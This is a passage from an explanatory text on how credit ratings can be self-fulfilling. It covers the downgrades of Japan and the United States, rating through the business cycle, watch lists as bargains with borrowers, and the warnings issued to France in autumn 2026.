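| 15 April 2002 | S&P | AA to AA- |
| 31 May 2002 | Moody's | Aa3 to A2 |

The Japan Times' *Moody's downgrades Japanese government debt* (1998) reports that after the first cut, the finance minister called Japan's bonds "the most creditworthy in the world". The Japan Times' *Moody's downgrades Japan's domestic bonds* (2001) reports that by December 2001, Moody's rated Japan's yen bonds two notches below its foreign-currency bonds. One would expect the reverse if the power to create money made yen debt safer, but Japan had little foreign-currency debt and huge foreign reserves.

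On 26 April 2002 Japan's finance ministry sent letters of complaint to all three agencies and published them. The ministry called the ratings too low, ruled out a default on yen debt, and pointed out that Japan had ample domestic savings and the largest foreign reserves in the world. It also asked the agencies to explain their criteria. "What kind of risk is contemplated as default?" an official asked, according to The Japan Times' *Protest letters sent on bond downgrade* (2002). The Institute for International Monetary Affairs (2002), a Tokyo research body, thought the ministry's purpose was to deter further downgrades by raising public awareness.

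If so, it failed, and Moody's cut the rating by two notches. The ministry had received a reply and written again before Moody's finished its review, the head of the Financial Services Agency said in *Press Conference by the Commissioner* (2002). Vincent Truglia, who ran Moody's government ratings, said the decision came from careful quantitative analysis. According to The Independent's *Japan falls below Botswana and Estonia in league table of credit worthiness*, Moody's pointed to a debt heading for 140% of national income, the highest of any developed country, and suggested aggressive monetary expansion or a wealth tax as ways to avoid default. By suggesting monetary expansion, Moody's partly conceded the ministry's point that a country able to create yen can always repay yen. Haruhiko Kuroda, the official who had signed the letters, told the journalist Wehrfritz that the agencies' explanations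 "have not been convincing".

Bond investors hardly reacted to the downgrade. The Japan Times' *Japan scrapes the barrel after latest downgrade* (2002) attributes this to Moody's advance warning and reports that the yen rose. An early warning can hide a downgrade's effect by raising yields beforehand, as may have happened in East Asia, but Japan's ten-year yield was about 1.4% at the end of May, no higher than before the warning in February. It fell below 1% by the end of the year and below 0.5% in June 2003.

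Japanese government bond yields did jump once, from about 1% in November 1998 to more than 2% in February 1999. In December, the finance ministry had announced that its Trust Fund Bureau, which invested the public's postal savings, would stop buying government bonds. This is a more likely cause of the jump than the first downgrade, which also came before it. The bureau resumed its purchases in February and yields fell back. Its withdrawal seems to have affected yields more than all the downgrades in the table.

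### Which explanations fit both countries

Domestic ownership of government debt, often given as the reason Japan avoided a funding crisis, cannot explain why the United States also avoided one. Japanese savers, banks and insurers held about 95% of their government's bonds in 2002. Foreigners, by contrast, held nearly half of publicly held Treasury bonds in 2011 and still hold close to 30%, according to the Fitch statement reproduced in *Fitch issues new statement and outlook on U.S. credit rating* (Mark, 2026).

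Long maturities are an even weaker explanation for why the United States and Japan avoided a funding crisis. American debt in 2011 had about five years left to run on average, roughly the same as Japanese debt in 2002, while Greek debt had nearly eight years at the end of 2009. Long maturities do give a government time, as Moody's acknowledges for France, whose debt averages 8.5 years. But French yields still reached a 24-year high in October 2026, as Ma (2026) reports in *France's latest debt warning describes a country where governance is breaking down*.

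Neither country's downgrades forced many investors to sell. AA+ is eight notches above the lowest investment grade, and A2 is four above it. American regulators announced on the day of S&P's cut that banks would need no extra capital against Treasury bonds. In Japan, the worry was Basel II, a planned international rule that would require banks to hold capital against government bonds rated A but not against those rated AA. With a risk weight of 20% and a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank would need 1.6 yen of capital for every 100 yen of bonds. But national regulators could keep the requirement at zero for their own government's debt in its own currency, as Asami (2002) notes in *格付けシステムの問題点は何か*, an article from the same Tokyo institute. The lack of forced sales helped both countries, but it can't fully explain why they avoided a funding crisis, because Greece, Ireland and Portugal lost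 access to the market while still rated investment grade.

The explanation that investors lacked a safer substitute fits the events of August 2011 well. They held almost $10 trillion of Treasury bonds, several times the German government's marketable debt, so most of them had no comparable asset to move into. The yen has never had the dollar's global role, but a Japanese insurer that owes pensions in yen needs safe yen assets, and only the Japanese government supplies enough of them. A Spanish insurer with obligations in euros could buy German bonds instead of Spanish ones. The explanation therefore depends partly on who controls the currency.

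### De Grauwe's comparison of Spain and the United Kingdom

De Grauwe (2012) builds on that difference in *A Fragile Eurozone in Search of a Better Governance*. In early 2011, Spain paid about two percentage points more than the United Kingdom on ten-year bonds, although Spanish debt was 72% of national income and British debt was 89%.

If investors begin to fear a Spanish default, they sell their Spanish bonds and buy German ones, and the euros leave Spain. The Spanish government then struggles to refinance its debt and cannot order the ECB to help, as De Grauwe explains in VoxEU's *Managing a fragile eurozone*, so the fear can bring about the default.

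If investors fear a British default, they sell their bonds for pounds and then sell the pounds. Someone else must buy those pounds, so the money stays in the British financial system, and much of it is likely to be reinvested in government bonds. The pound falls, which helps exporters. If the government still cannot find lenders, the Bank of England can buy its bonds. Knowing this reassures investors, as the ECB's promise later did in Spain.

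Of the five explanations, only the power to create money covers the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom while excluding Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. A government with this power can still default, as Russia did on rouble bonds in August 1998 while it was trying to hold its exchange rate. The fund manager Warren Mosler's *My 2002 letter on the ratings agencies downgrading of Japan* (reprinted by Mosler Economics, 2009) limits the argument to governments whose currency floats freely.

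### Inflation in place of default

A more serious objection is that lenders can lose just as much if the central bank pays them with newly created money. If someone lends 100 in return for 110 and prices unexpectedly rise by 10%, the 110 buys only what the original 100 would have bought. Calvo's 1988 article treats inflation as a form of repudiation and finds several possible outcomes in that case too.

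A country with its own currency can still face self-fulfilling increases in interest rates. But a credit rating forecasts default, so a lender who fears inflation will learn more from prices and central bank policy than from the rating.

Inflation was no obstacle to central bank bond purchases in 2002, when Japanese prices were falling and the Bank of Japan was already buying a trillion yen of government bonds a month, or in 2011, when the Federal Reserve had just finished buying $600 billion. It is more of an obstacle now, because a central bank that bought large amounts of bonds while trying to curb inflation would be working against its own policy. Japan's ten-year yield reached 3.115% in September 2026, the highest for nearly thirty years, and the American yield briefly passed 5.2%, largely because investors expected central banks to raise rates to fight inflation, according to News On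 Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years*. A rating agency warned in October that the United States was "increasingly exposed to shifts in market sentiment", as Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. debt is increasingly at the mercy of the market*.

### A buyer of last resort in the loan example

In the loan example, default forecasts of 9.1%, 33.3% and 100% were all self-confirming. Suppose there is also a buyer who will always lend the borrower 100 in return for a promise to repay 140. If the rater announces 33.3%, private lenders ask for 150, so the borrower goes to the buyer instead. It then defaults only if revenue is below 140, which has a probability of 27.3%, so the 33.3% forecast is wrong. A forecast of certain default is wrong for the same reason. If the rater keeps correcting its forecast, it ends at 9.1%.

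| Repayment the buyer asks for | Self-confirming forecasts of default |
|---|---|
| No buyer | 9.1%, 33.3%, 100% |
| 160 | 9.1%, 33.3%, 39.4% |
| 140 | 9.1% |
| 110 | 9.1% |

The buyer must charge less than 150, the charge at the tipping point. If it charges 160, it prevents certain default but leaves two bad outcomes. If it charges 140 or 110, the rating can no longer determine the outcome. Private lenders then know that the borrower will survive the refinancing, so they charge 110 themselves and the buyer never has to lend.

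This rescue costs nothing because the borrower was sound. If every possible revenue falls by 5, no private lender can break even at any interest rate. A buyer asking for 110 in repayment would still keep the borrower funded, with a 12.1% chance of default, but would get back only 96.7 on average. When a central bank buys bonds on such terms, the loss falls on taxpayers or, through inflation, on holders of the currency. Lenders may doubt that the central bank would accept such a loss, and then a rating could matter again.

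A buyer of last resort also cannot help a government that is forbidden to borrow. If Congress refused to raise the debt ceiling, the Treasury could not issue new bonds to the Federal Reserve or anyone else. S&P and Fitch pointed to this danger, and a downgrade has little effect on it, except perhaps by warning Congress.

### Were the downgrades wrong?

Bellows argued that investors had already judged the United States able and willing to pay. Low yields seem to support him only weakly, because yields are a poor measure of small default risks, and AA+ implies only a small risk. The absence of a default is also weak evidence. If Japan's true default risk since 2002 had been 0.1% a year, it would have had a 97.6% chance of avoiding default over the next 24 years, compared with 99.8% if the risk had been 0.01% a year.

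The American downgrades therefore look defensible. A one-notch cut is a reasonable way to reflect repeated brinkmanship over the debt ceiling and a rising interest bill. Since the cut could not itself cause a default, S&P had little reason to withhold it.

Japan's A2 rating is harder to defend. Moody's raised it by three notches between 2007 and 2009, although Japan's debt was larger by then than in 2002. Moody's had probably given too little weight to Japan's ability to finance itself.

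The downgrades can still hurt banks and companies through the sovereign ceiling, since no central bank backs their bonds. The cost to the governments themselves is probably small. If a downgrade added a tenth of a percentage point to the interest rate on all $31.8 trillion of American debt, annual interest payments would eventually rise by about $32 billion, or 1.6% of the 2026 deficit.

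## Rating through the business cycle to avoid frequent changes

Agencies try to ignore the temporary effects of booms and recessions, a practice known as rating through the cycle. They therefore do not change a rating every time a borrower's risk of default changes. S&P wrote in 2002 that there was no need to lower a rating if "better times are just around the corner", as Amato and Furfine (2003) note in *Are credit ratings procyclical?* If downgrades can cause defaults, ignoring a temporary rise in risk should prevent some of them. But an agency that waits too long may have to make a steeper cut later.

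### One company rated in two ways

A point-in-time estimate measures the current risk of default, often over a single year. A through-the-cycle rating covers the next several years and reflects only changes in credit quality that the agency expects to last. The agency also waits to adjust a rating until the change needed is large and unlikely to be reversed, and may then make only part of that change.

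Suppose a company rated BBB+ enters a recession. It permanently loses some customers, which lowers its credit quality by two notches, and weak demand lowers it by up to three more until the economy recovers. The agency changes the rating only when the lasting loss puts the company at least 1.8 notches away from its current rating, and then closes 70% of that gap. Altman and Rijken (2005) found that this rule best fits S&P's behaviour in *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*.

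| Month | Lasting loss (notches) | Temporary loss (notches) | Point-in-time rating | Through-the-cycle rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | BBB- | BBB+ |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | BB | BBB+ |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | BB | BBB |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | BB+ | BBB |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | BBB- | BBB |

The point-in-time rating changes four times and spends at least a year in junk, which could force investors to sell and set off rating triggers. The through-the-cycle rating changes once and stays at investment grade.

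However, the company ends the recession with a rating one notch too high. The agency has made 1.4 notches of a two-notch change and rounded the result, so it has yet to make the remaining 0.6. A further lasting loss of only 1.2 notches in credit quality would lead to a two-notch downgrade, from BBB to BB+, which is junk. An upgrade would require an improvement of 2.4 notches.

### How far credit quality must move

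Altman and Rijken (2004), in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability*, found that the agencies' reluctance to act does more to explain why ratings change so rarely than their long horizon does. Altman and Rijken (2005) give the details in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability*, using S&P's ratings of 1,629 companies from 1981 to 2001. They built a model that predicted each company's rating from six variables, including its size, its retained earnings and the market value of its shares relative to its liabilities. They then looked for the rule that made the model's ratings move as S&P's did, and arrived at the threshold of 1.8 notches. When a change passed that threshold, S&P seemed to make 70% of it if it was downward and 60% if it was upward.

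S&P's ratings had a 5.6% chance of changing in any quarter. The model's ratings had a 27% chance without the threshold and the partial adjustment, and ratings based on the risk of default within a year had about a 40% chance. According to the other 2005 article, the long horizon and the cautious changes contribute equally to the extra stability, so the exact split is uncertain.

This stability delays rating changes, which lagged the point-in-time estimates by about half a year for downgrades and nine months for upgrades. Altman and Rijken also compared how well the ratings separated companies that later defaulted from those that survived, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 100 (perfect). Over one year, S&P scored 6 points lower than a model that used only public data. The through-the-cycle method lowered S&P's score by 8 points, while S&P's better information raised it by 2. Over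 six years, S&P scored about 1 point higher than the model. A through-the-cycle rating is therefore more useful to an investor who plans to hold a bond for years than to a lender deciding whether to renew a loan next month.

### Why one downgrade tends to follow another

Moody's says it changes a rating only when it is unlikely to reverse the change soon. Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, simulated this policy. Each company's credit quality moved at random every month for ten years, and a simulated agency sorted the companies into 17 grades. Most companies that cross the boundary between two grades cross it only slightly, so an agency that reacted to every crossing would often reverse itself. To prevent this, the simulated agency waited until a company was far enough past the boundary that a return was unlikely.

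The table shows results from 10,000 simulated histories under each policy. The companies start at roughly BB, with a 0.94% chance of default within a year.

| Agency's policy | Ratings unchanged after a year | Repeat changes for each reversal | Median default risk one month before first downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to every crossing | 35% | 0.39 | 1.04% |
| Accept a 20% chance of return within six months | 55% | 1.71 | 1.30% |
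| Accept a 10% chance of return within a year | 87% | 4.01 | 2.41% |

Under the strictest policy, the agency acts only after default risk has more than doubled. One downgrade then tends to be followed by another, because a company that has moved well past one boundary is already close to the next. The middle row resembles real ratings. For bonds issued between 1970 and 1985, the economists Altman and Kao found an average of about 1.75 rating changes in the same direction as the previous change for each reversal.

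Agencies may also be slow because reviews are costly. *Why They Keep Missing* finds evidence of this for government ratings, which agencies do not reassess continuously. But when Löffler simulated an agency that reviewed ratings twice a year and made no effort to avoid reversals, there were only 0.80 changes in the same direction as the previous one for each reversal. Infrequent reviews alone therefore cannot explain why downgrades come in runs.

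Moody's wrote in 2002 that "the potentially self-fulfilling nature of ratings" obliged it to take particular care to avoid mistaken downgrades. It may also have a commercial reason for caution. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, found that Moody's own share price fell noticeably when it reversed a rating, but did not consistently fall when a highly rated borrower defaulted. Not all investors want this much stability. In a 1998 survey cited by Altman and Rijken, 70% said that ratings should reflect recent changes in default risk even if those changes were likely to be reversed within a year.

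### Are new ratings harsher in a recession?

If agencies ignored the business cycle, a company with the same finances would get the same rating in a boom as in a recession. Amato and Furfine tested this with S&P's ratings of American companies, allowing for size, debt, profits, interest costs and the riskiness of their shares. In 10,144 yearly observations, they found little sign that ratings were harsher in recessions.

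Many of those ratings were old, however, and S&P might not have reviewed them recently. Amato and Furfine therefore repeated the test on 2,353 ratings that S&P had just issued or changed, and these were clearly harsher in bad times. Moving from strong to weak economic growth, with each company's figures held fixed, changed 26% of the predicted ratings, mostly by one full letter grade. Of the 836 companies with a predicted rating of BBB in good times, 174 had a predicted rating of junk in bad times. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the share of changed ratings was 12% and 56% under other measures of the business cycle.

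The study suggests that agencies usually leave ratings alone but overreact when they do change them. This would make the through-the-cycle method much less protective than it sounds. But a company that S&P downgrades in a recession probably has problems that its published accounts do not yet show, so the downgrade would look too pessimistic in the study. Adding the latest year's accounts did not remove the effect, though even those can be many months old.

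Amato and Furfine also offer an explanation based on feedback. If investors lose confidence in a company, its risk of default may rise even though its finances have not changed, and a lower rating would then be accurate. Their study cannot distinguish this from an overreaction.

### Does a slow rating prevent a spiral?

The loan example shows how a slow rating could help. If every possible revenue falls by 3.1, the only accurate forecast is certain default. But suppose the rater keeps its old forecast of 9.1% and lenders believe it. They then charge 110 for a loan of 100, and the true probability of default is 11.0%. The old forecast is about two percentage points too low, but it saves the borrower from certain default. Lenders bear the cost, since they get back only 97.9 on average. If revenue recovers before the loan is due, they break even on average.

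This works only while lenders trust the rating. Lenders who know that ratings change slowly will look for other information and may refuse to lend before the agency acts. The rater must also correct its forecast eventually, and the forecast would then jump from 9.1% to 100%. A rater that kept up with the fall in revenue would have raised its forecast in steps, which would have given some warning. Agencies partly make up for slow ratings by publishing outlooks.

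Delaying downgrades can also make them arrive together. Suppose 100 companies are weaker than their ratings imply, by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1.8 notches. If each loses another 0.3 of a notch, about 17 reach the 1.8-notch threshold for a downgrade. But if a recession has already left all of them between 1.2 and 1.8 notches below their ratings, again spread evenly, the same loss leads to 50 downgrades. The late, steep cuts that Ferri and colleagues criticised in East Asia fit this pattern.

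The agency must also decide which troubles are temporary, and its own rating may affect whether they are. At month 12 in the earlier example, most of the company's loss of credit quality is temporary. If a downgrade to BB led lenders to call in their loans, the company might never recover, and the agency would seem to have been right to treat the damage as lasting.

Banks generally need more capital against loans to companies with lower ratings, so a wave of downgrades could lead them to lend less. Banque de France's *Are credit ratings procyclical?* examined the six largest French banks during the 2020 pandemic recession and found that the many downgrades that year did not significantly raise the average risk weights used to calculate their capital requirements. It also concluded from earlier research that ratings are less procyclical than credit spreads. These findings are encouraging,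 but governments and central banks gave companies enormous support in 2020, and we can learn little about the companies that were downgraded to junk from an average across six big banks.

Ratings that change slowly probably help a borrower through a short scare, especially if it has no large debt to renew in the meantime. They offer little protection in a long crisis, when the agency has to downgrade anyway and may have to cut the rating by several notches at once.

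### How government ratings respond to higher interest costs

For governments, the speed of a rating also depends on which figures the agency watches. A government's debt, measured as a share of national income, changes each year by approximately

(*r* − *g*) × *d* + primary deficit,

where *d* is the debt, *r* is the average interest rate on it, *g* is the growth rate of national income, and the primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments.

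Suppose debt is 100% of national income, the interest rate is 3%, growth is 4% and the primary deficit is 1%. Debt is then stable. If the average interest rate rises to 5%, debt reaches 102% after one year and about 110% after five. An agency that forecast the debt would see the problem immediately, but one that looked mainly at current debt would see little change for a year or more.

The agencies seem closer to the second type. Blanchard, Leigh and Mishra (2026), in *Ratings, Debt, and Deficits*, compared government ratings with a simple model in which a government defaults if its debt rises above a certain share of national income. Their data cover the big three agencies' ratings of 35 advanced economies from 1995 to 2025, as Mattone (2026) reports in *Il calendario autunnale dei giudizi delle agenzie di rating*. The agencies gave much more weight to current debt, relative to forecast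 primary balances, than the model implied. They also understated the effect of the gap between interest and growth rates.

As in the eurozone, higher market yields take years to fully affect a government's average interest cost. In *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) report that ten-year yields in G7 countries rose by more than one percentage point on average between February and September 2026. They expect governments' average interest cost to reach only 3.7% in 2031, up from 2.3% in 2021. However, several governments are borrowing for shorter periods, which speeds up the effect. If agencies then wait for the debt itself to grow, a rise in yields may not affect ratings for several years.

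This delay weakens any spiral between yields and downgrades. But the debt keeps growing, and the government may need larger budget cuts by the time a downgrade comes. Fitch estimated in October 2026 that France would have to cut its primary deficit from 2.9% of national income to 0.4% to stabilise its debt, the news site Wallstreetcn reports. If France's average interest cost rose to current market yields, it would need further cuts worth 3.1% of national income. More than half of the total adjustment would therefore be needed to cover interest costs that France mostly does not yet pay. Fitch does watch interest costs, and lists their share of government revenue among the figures that could lead it to downgrade the United States.

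Blanchard and colleagues also found that countries with the same debt and forecast primary balances had very different ratings. These differences need not be mistakes. For example, Fitch keeps the United States in the AA range largely because of the dollar's role as a reserve currency, according to Fortune's *The US is in a league of its own* (2026).

The country effects also matter for the claim by Gärtner and colleagues that Fitch rated four eurozone countries too low. If permanent differences between countries are common, the smaller of the study's two estimates is the better guide because it allows for them.

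A large country effect can keep a rating high while interest costs rise, since it does not depend on the budget figures. It also makes a sudden fall possible, because an agency that lost confidence in the country's currency or political institutions could cut the rating by several notches before the country's debt had changed.

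## Outlooks and watch lists: warning before a downgrade

An agency that changes its ratings slowly often expects problems well before it downgrades a borrower. It can warn investors by giving the rating a negative outlook or by putting it on watch for a possible downgrade. Neither step changes the letter grade, so neither sets off an ordinary rating trigger. A warning also gives the borrower time to repair its finances, and some economists think this is why a watch is valuable. But lenders see the warning too, and may withdraw their funding before the borrower can make those repairs.

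### What the warnings mean

An outlook gives the likely direction of a rating over the next one to two years. Every long-term rating has one, so *De toegevoegde waarde van credit ratings* (Boot, 2006) describes it as a refinement of the rating itself. A watch responds to a specific development, such as a merger, and usually lasts less than 90 days. S&P calls it CreditWatch, Moody's calls it a review and Fitch calls it Rating Watch. S&P assigns a negative outlook if it sees at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, and puts the rating on watch if the chance is at least one in two.

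Since October 1991, a committee at Moody's has decided both whether to open a review and how to end it. During a review, analysts question the borrower's managers and ask for more information. Hirsch and Bannier (2008), in *The Economics of Rating Watchlists*, studied Moody's reviews up to 2004. The median review lasted 79 days, though some took almost nine months. Of the reviews for a possible downgrade, 64% ended in one. In an earlier study they cite, Moody's found that it had confirmed the rating in about a quarter of such reviews and almost never raised it. Between 2000 and 2004, more than half of Moody's rating actions followed a review.

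### A firm that does what its lenders expect

The published version of *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) keeps the central idea of Boot and Milbourn's 2002 draft, that a good firm gambles if lenders expect it to. For example, a company that pays 15% on its debt cannot profit from a safe project that returns 10%.

The draft's formulas show how a rating can prevent this. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and the interest rate on a safe loan is zero. A safe project pays 140 for certain. A risky one pays 148 with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 118.4. Good firms make up 90% of the total and can choose either project, while bad firms have only the risky one. Lenders cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart or observe which project a firm chooses.

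If lenders expect good firms to choose the safe project, they put the probability of repayment at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. To break even, they charge 100 / 0.98, or about 102. If they expect every firm to take the risky project, they charge 100 / 0.8 = 125.

A good firm that owes *F* keeps 140 − *F* if it chooses the safe project. If it chooses the risky one, it keeps 0.8 × (148 − *F*) on average, because it repays nothing when the project fails. The two amounts are equal when *F* is 108, so the firm prefers the safe project below that level of debt and the risky one above it.

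| What lenders expect | Charge | Good firm keeps, safe project | Good firm keeps, risky project | Resulting default rate, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 102.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 | 2% |
| Risky project | 125.0 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 20% |

Forecasts of 2% and 20% would both prove accurate. Lenders break even either way, but the pessimistic outcome is wasteful because good firms give up a project worth 140 for one worth 118.4.

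Now suppose an agency gives the firm a good rating, and a share α of investors trust it and charge 102. Even if everyone else fears the worst and charges 125, the firm's average charge is

102α + 125(1 − α).

This falls to 108 when α is about 74%. If more investors than that follow the rating, the firm will choose the safe project whatever the others believe. The others can work this out, so they charge 102 as well, and the rating proves accurate.

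The share of followers needed depends on how many firms are good.

| Good firms | Charge if lenders expect the safe project | Followers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0 | 68% |
| 90% | 102.0 | 74% |
| 80% | 104.2 | 82% |
| 70% | 106.4 | 91% |
| 60% | 108.7 | No share is enough |

If fewer than about 63% of firms are good, even optimistic lenders must charge more than 108, and every good firm gambles. A rating therefore affects the outcome least when lenders distrust the market most. Boot and Milbourn similarly argue that ratings are most valuable when investors' opinions differ, but that the agency may be unable to bring those opinions together if they differ too much.

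In the draft, the followers are institutions such as pension funds, whose mandates allow them to buy only highly rated bonds. But these mandates don't set the interest rate a fund must accept, so a fund that was allowed to buy the bond could still ask for 125. The draft assumes that the funds also believe the rating, which mandates alone don't justify.

### The watch as a bargain

In the 2006 version, the implicit bargain between agency and borrower gives investors the reason they need to believe that a highly rated firm will stay safe. If bad news threatens to push a firm into a riskier strategy, the agency puts the firm's rating on watch. The firm must then reduce its risk within a certain period or be downgraded.

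In the example, a good firm keeps 38.0 if lenders trust it and 18.4 if they do not, a difference of 19.6. Suppose it could sell a subsidiary at a cost of 8, and that this would raise its chance of keeping the rating from 20% to 80%. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 19.6, or about 11.7, which exceeds the cost, so the firm sells. If lenders ignored ratings, the firm would gain nothing by keeping its rating and would have no reason to sell, so the agency's influence over the firm comes from the investors who follow its ratings.

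Agencies sometimes say publicly what a company must do to keep a certain rating. S&P put the German energy company E.ON on watch in February 2006. Hirsch and Bannier report that in August S&P announced that E.ON's cash flow would have to exceed 20% of its adjusted net debt if the company was to keep a rating in the A category.

Other bargains between issuers and agencies fail. Boot and Milbourn describe how S&P and Moody's put British Telecom on watch in the spring of 2000 and cut its rating by four notches about four months later. Both agencies cut Deutsche Telekom's rating by three notches that October, also after more than three months on watch. Negotiation sometimes continued after a downgrade. Moody's gave KPN and France Telecom 12 to 18 months to bring their debts into line with their new, lower ratings.

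The theory predicts that the less likely investors think a company is to keep its rating, the more its shares will fall when the watch begins and the less they will fall on a downgrade. Suppose the shares are worth 100 if the company keeps its rating and 80 if it loses it. If investors think it has a 75% chance of keeping the rating, the shares fall to 95 when the watch begins, then drop by 15 on a downgrade or rise by 5 if the agency confirms the rating. If investors put the chance at 25%, the shares fall to 85 when the watch begins and lose only 5 more on a downgrade. Boot expects this pattern because investors judge how well the firm's efforts are likely to work. But the arithmetic would be the same if the outcome depended entirely on luck, so finding the pattern would not prove that a bargain exists.

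### Did watches change what a downgrade conveys?

Hirsch and Bannier tested the theory with Moody's ratings from April 1982 to December 2004. They matched 3,651 downgrades to share prices, then excluded those that coincided with other news about the company, leaving 3,180. For each, they measured how far the shares moved relative to the market between the day before and the day after.

| Event | Average change in share price, relative to the market |
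|---|---|
| Downgrade before October 1991 | −2.16% |
| Downgrade from October 1991 | −3.26% |
| Downgrade from October 1991, without a review | −3.99% |
| Downgrade from October 1991, after a review | −2.14% |
| Start of a review for a possible downgrade | −3.41% |

They conclude that downgrades became more informative after Moody's introduced formal reviews. This held after they controlled for recessions, company debt and previous rating. But the whole increase came from downgrades without a review, while those that followed a review moved prices no more than downgrades had before 1991. Perhaps investors who are used to a warning take its absence as a sign that the trouble is serious.

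Hirsch and Bannier also ask why Moody's uses reviews. They argue that if Moody's only wants more time to study the company, a downgrade should convey as much after a review as without one. If a review is instead a bargain with the company to repair its finances, a direct downgrade means that the company is unable to do so, while a downgrade after a review means that it was able to but did not do enough. They expect investors to see inability as the more serious problem, and the smaller fall after a review fits this.

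It also fits a simpler explanation. Once a review begins, investors know that a downgrade is more likely than not, so part of the fall comes early. To allow for this, Hirsch and Bannier measured share prices from the start of each review to its end. Shares fell only 0.67% on average when Moody's downgraded a company after a review, but 13.09% over a period of typical review length when it downgraded without one. Early selling therefore cannot explain the difference.

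Moody's choice of companies might explain it, however. It was more likely to review large companies with low debt and strong cash flow, whose shares might have held up better anyway. Hirsch and Bannier try to correct for this by assuming that a company's size affects its chance of a review but has no separate effect on how its shares react. The assumption is doubtful, because more analysts follow large companies and investors may see their downgrades coming.

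The published version of *The economic function of credit rating agencies* (Bannier and Hirsch, 2010) limits the claim to weaker borrowers. For them, a review seems to work as a bargain that discourages the company from taking more risk, while for strong borrowers it mainly improves the information that investors receive. This is plausible, since a weak company has more to gain from gambling with its lenders' money. But share prices are indirect evidence. It would be more convincing to show that companies on watch cut more debt or sold more assets than similar companies that received no warning.

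### When the warning starts the run

A borrower that must refinance soon may suffer as much from a warning as from a downgrade. In Hirsch and Bannier's data, shares fell further when a review began than at the downgrade that followed, although reviews often begin just as the bad news that prompted them comes out. Kiff, Nowak and Schumacher's results for governments are mostly similar.

The rollover game shows why this could be dangerous. Suppose lenders renew their loans only if they see at least an 80% chance of repayment, and a borrower will repay unless it is downgraded, in which case it will default. If lenders believe 64% of reviews end in a downgrade, they put the chance of repayment at 36%. They all refuse to renew as soon as the review begins, and the borrower defaults before the agency has made a decision.

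Lenders would stay if they thought the chance of a downgrade was 20% or less. That chance depends on whether the borrower can repair its finances, which may depend on whether lenders stay. A warning can therefore have two self-confirming outcomes. Either lenders stay and the borrower repairs its finances, or they leave and it is downgraded. Ambac came close to the second outcome in January 2008, when it dropped its first attempt to raise capital after Moody's opened a review.

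Rating triggers can also weaken the bargain, because agencies hesitate to issue a downgrade that might push a company into default. A company that doubts the agency will downgrade it has less reason to take expensive steps to strengthen its finances. The bargain should therefore work best if a downgrade would hurt the borrower without causing a default, and if the borrower has no large debt to renew while it is on watch.

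An agency that gave no warnings could avoid starting a run, but every downgrade would come as more of a surprise. Lenders who knew of this policy might also worry about borrowers that were in no trouble.

### France in autumn 2026

All three agencies warned France when its borrowing costs were already high. In October 2026 the country had a public debt of 119% of national income, a divided parliament, a presidential election due in the spring, and protests that had turned into riots. The ten-year yield peaked at 5.14% on 22 October, according to Reuters' *French bond selloff eases as country spared ratings downgrade* (2026). The spread over German bonds peaked above 1.7 percentage points, the widest for about 15 years, according to dpa-AFX's *Fitch senkt Ausblick für Frankreich auf negativ* (2026).

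The agencies then announced their decisions, on dates that European Union rules require them to set in advance. On Friday 23 October, Moody's kept France at Aa3 with a negative outlook. The following Monday, the yield fell from 5.02% to 4.98% and the spread from 1.66 to 1.61 points. A strategist at the German bank Commerzbank told clients that Moody's had "surprisingly stayed put". If investors had also expected a downgrade, their fear of it may have helped to raise yields earlier in the month. Relief about the rating could explain Monday's fall, but so could the calmer protests that weekend and a dip in oil prices.

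On 30 October, Fitch kept France at A+ but lowered its outlook from stable to negative, citing higher borrowing costs, weaker growth and a wider deficit, according to Xinhua's *Fitch revises France's IDRs outlook to negative* (2026). It forecast that interest payments would rise to 3.3% of national income in 2028, according to Morningstar's *Fitch Lowers France's Outlook to Negative From Stable* (2026). Higher market yields had therefore contributed to the warning. If the warning raised yields further, the increase would strengthen the case for a downgrade.

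There is little sign of this so far. By 2 November, the first trading day after Fitch's decision, dpa-AFX described the market as somewhat calmer than at its October peak. ABC Bourse's *L'écart de taux se creuse entre la France et l'Allemagne* (2026) reports that the spread widened again on 16 November, but that was more than two weeks after the warning.

S&P also moved its outlook on France from stable to negative on 27 November but kept the rating at A+. It expected a deficit of 5.5% of national income in 2026 and 5.3% in 2027. Xinhua's *S&P affirms France's sovereign credit rating, revises outlook to negative* (2026) reports that S&P warned it could downgrade France if the deficit did not fall meaningfully over the next two years or if growth stayed below its forecasts. French yields fell along with others in the eurozone on the morning of Monday 30 November, according to ABC Bourse's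 *Les taux globalement en baisse en zone euro* (2026).

The government responded much as a firm on watch might. Euronews' *France pushes 'responsible' 2027 budget as Fitch cuts debt outlook to 'negative'* (2026) reports that after Fitch's decision, the government insisted on the "absolute necessity" of passing a budget by the end of the year. Euronews' *France's credit outlook cut to negative by S&P* (2026) quotes the finance minister, Roland Lescure, as saying after S&P's decision that it was "a very clear signal that we must have a budget". Lescure wanted a deficit of no more than 5% of national income. Moody's had similarly said in October that its Aa3 rating assumed a budget that would reduce the deficit.

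However, the bargain is weaker than one with a company because a finance minister cannot promise parliament's votes. Ma reports that Moody's thought the government might have to adopt the budget by decree and expected a deficit of 5.2% even then. The threat is also fairly mild, since a cut from A+ to A would leave France four notches above the lowest investment grade and so would probably force few investors to sell.

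France also has time because its debt has an average maturity of about 8.5 years, so higher yields raise its interest payments gradually. Suppose that each year a tenth of the existing debt comes due and the government borrows another 5% of national income to cover its deficit. If yields stay one percentage point higher, annual interest payments rise by about 0.17% of national income in the first year and 0.85% by the fifth. S&P may therefore have to decide whether to downgrade France before most of the extra interest reaches the budget.

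## How the European Central Bank set aside its rating thresholds

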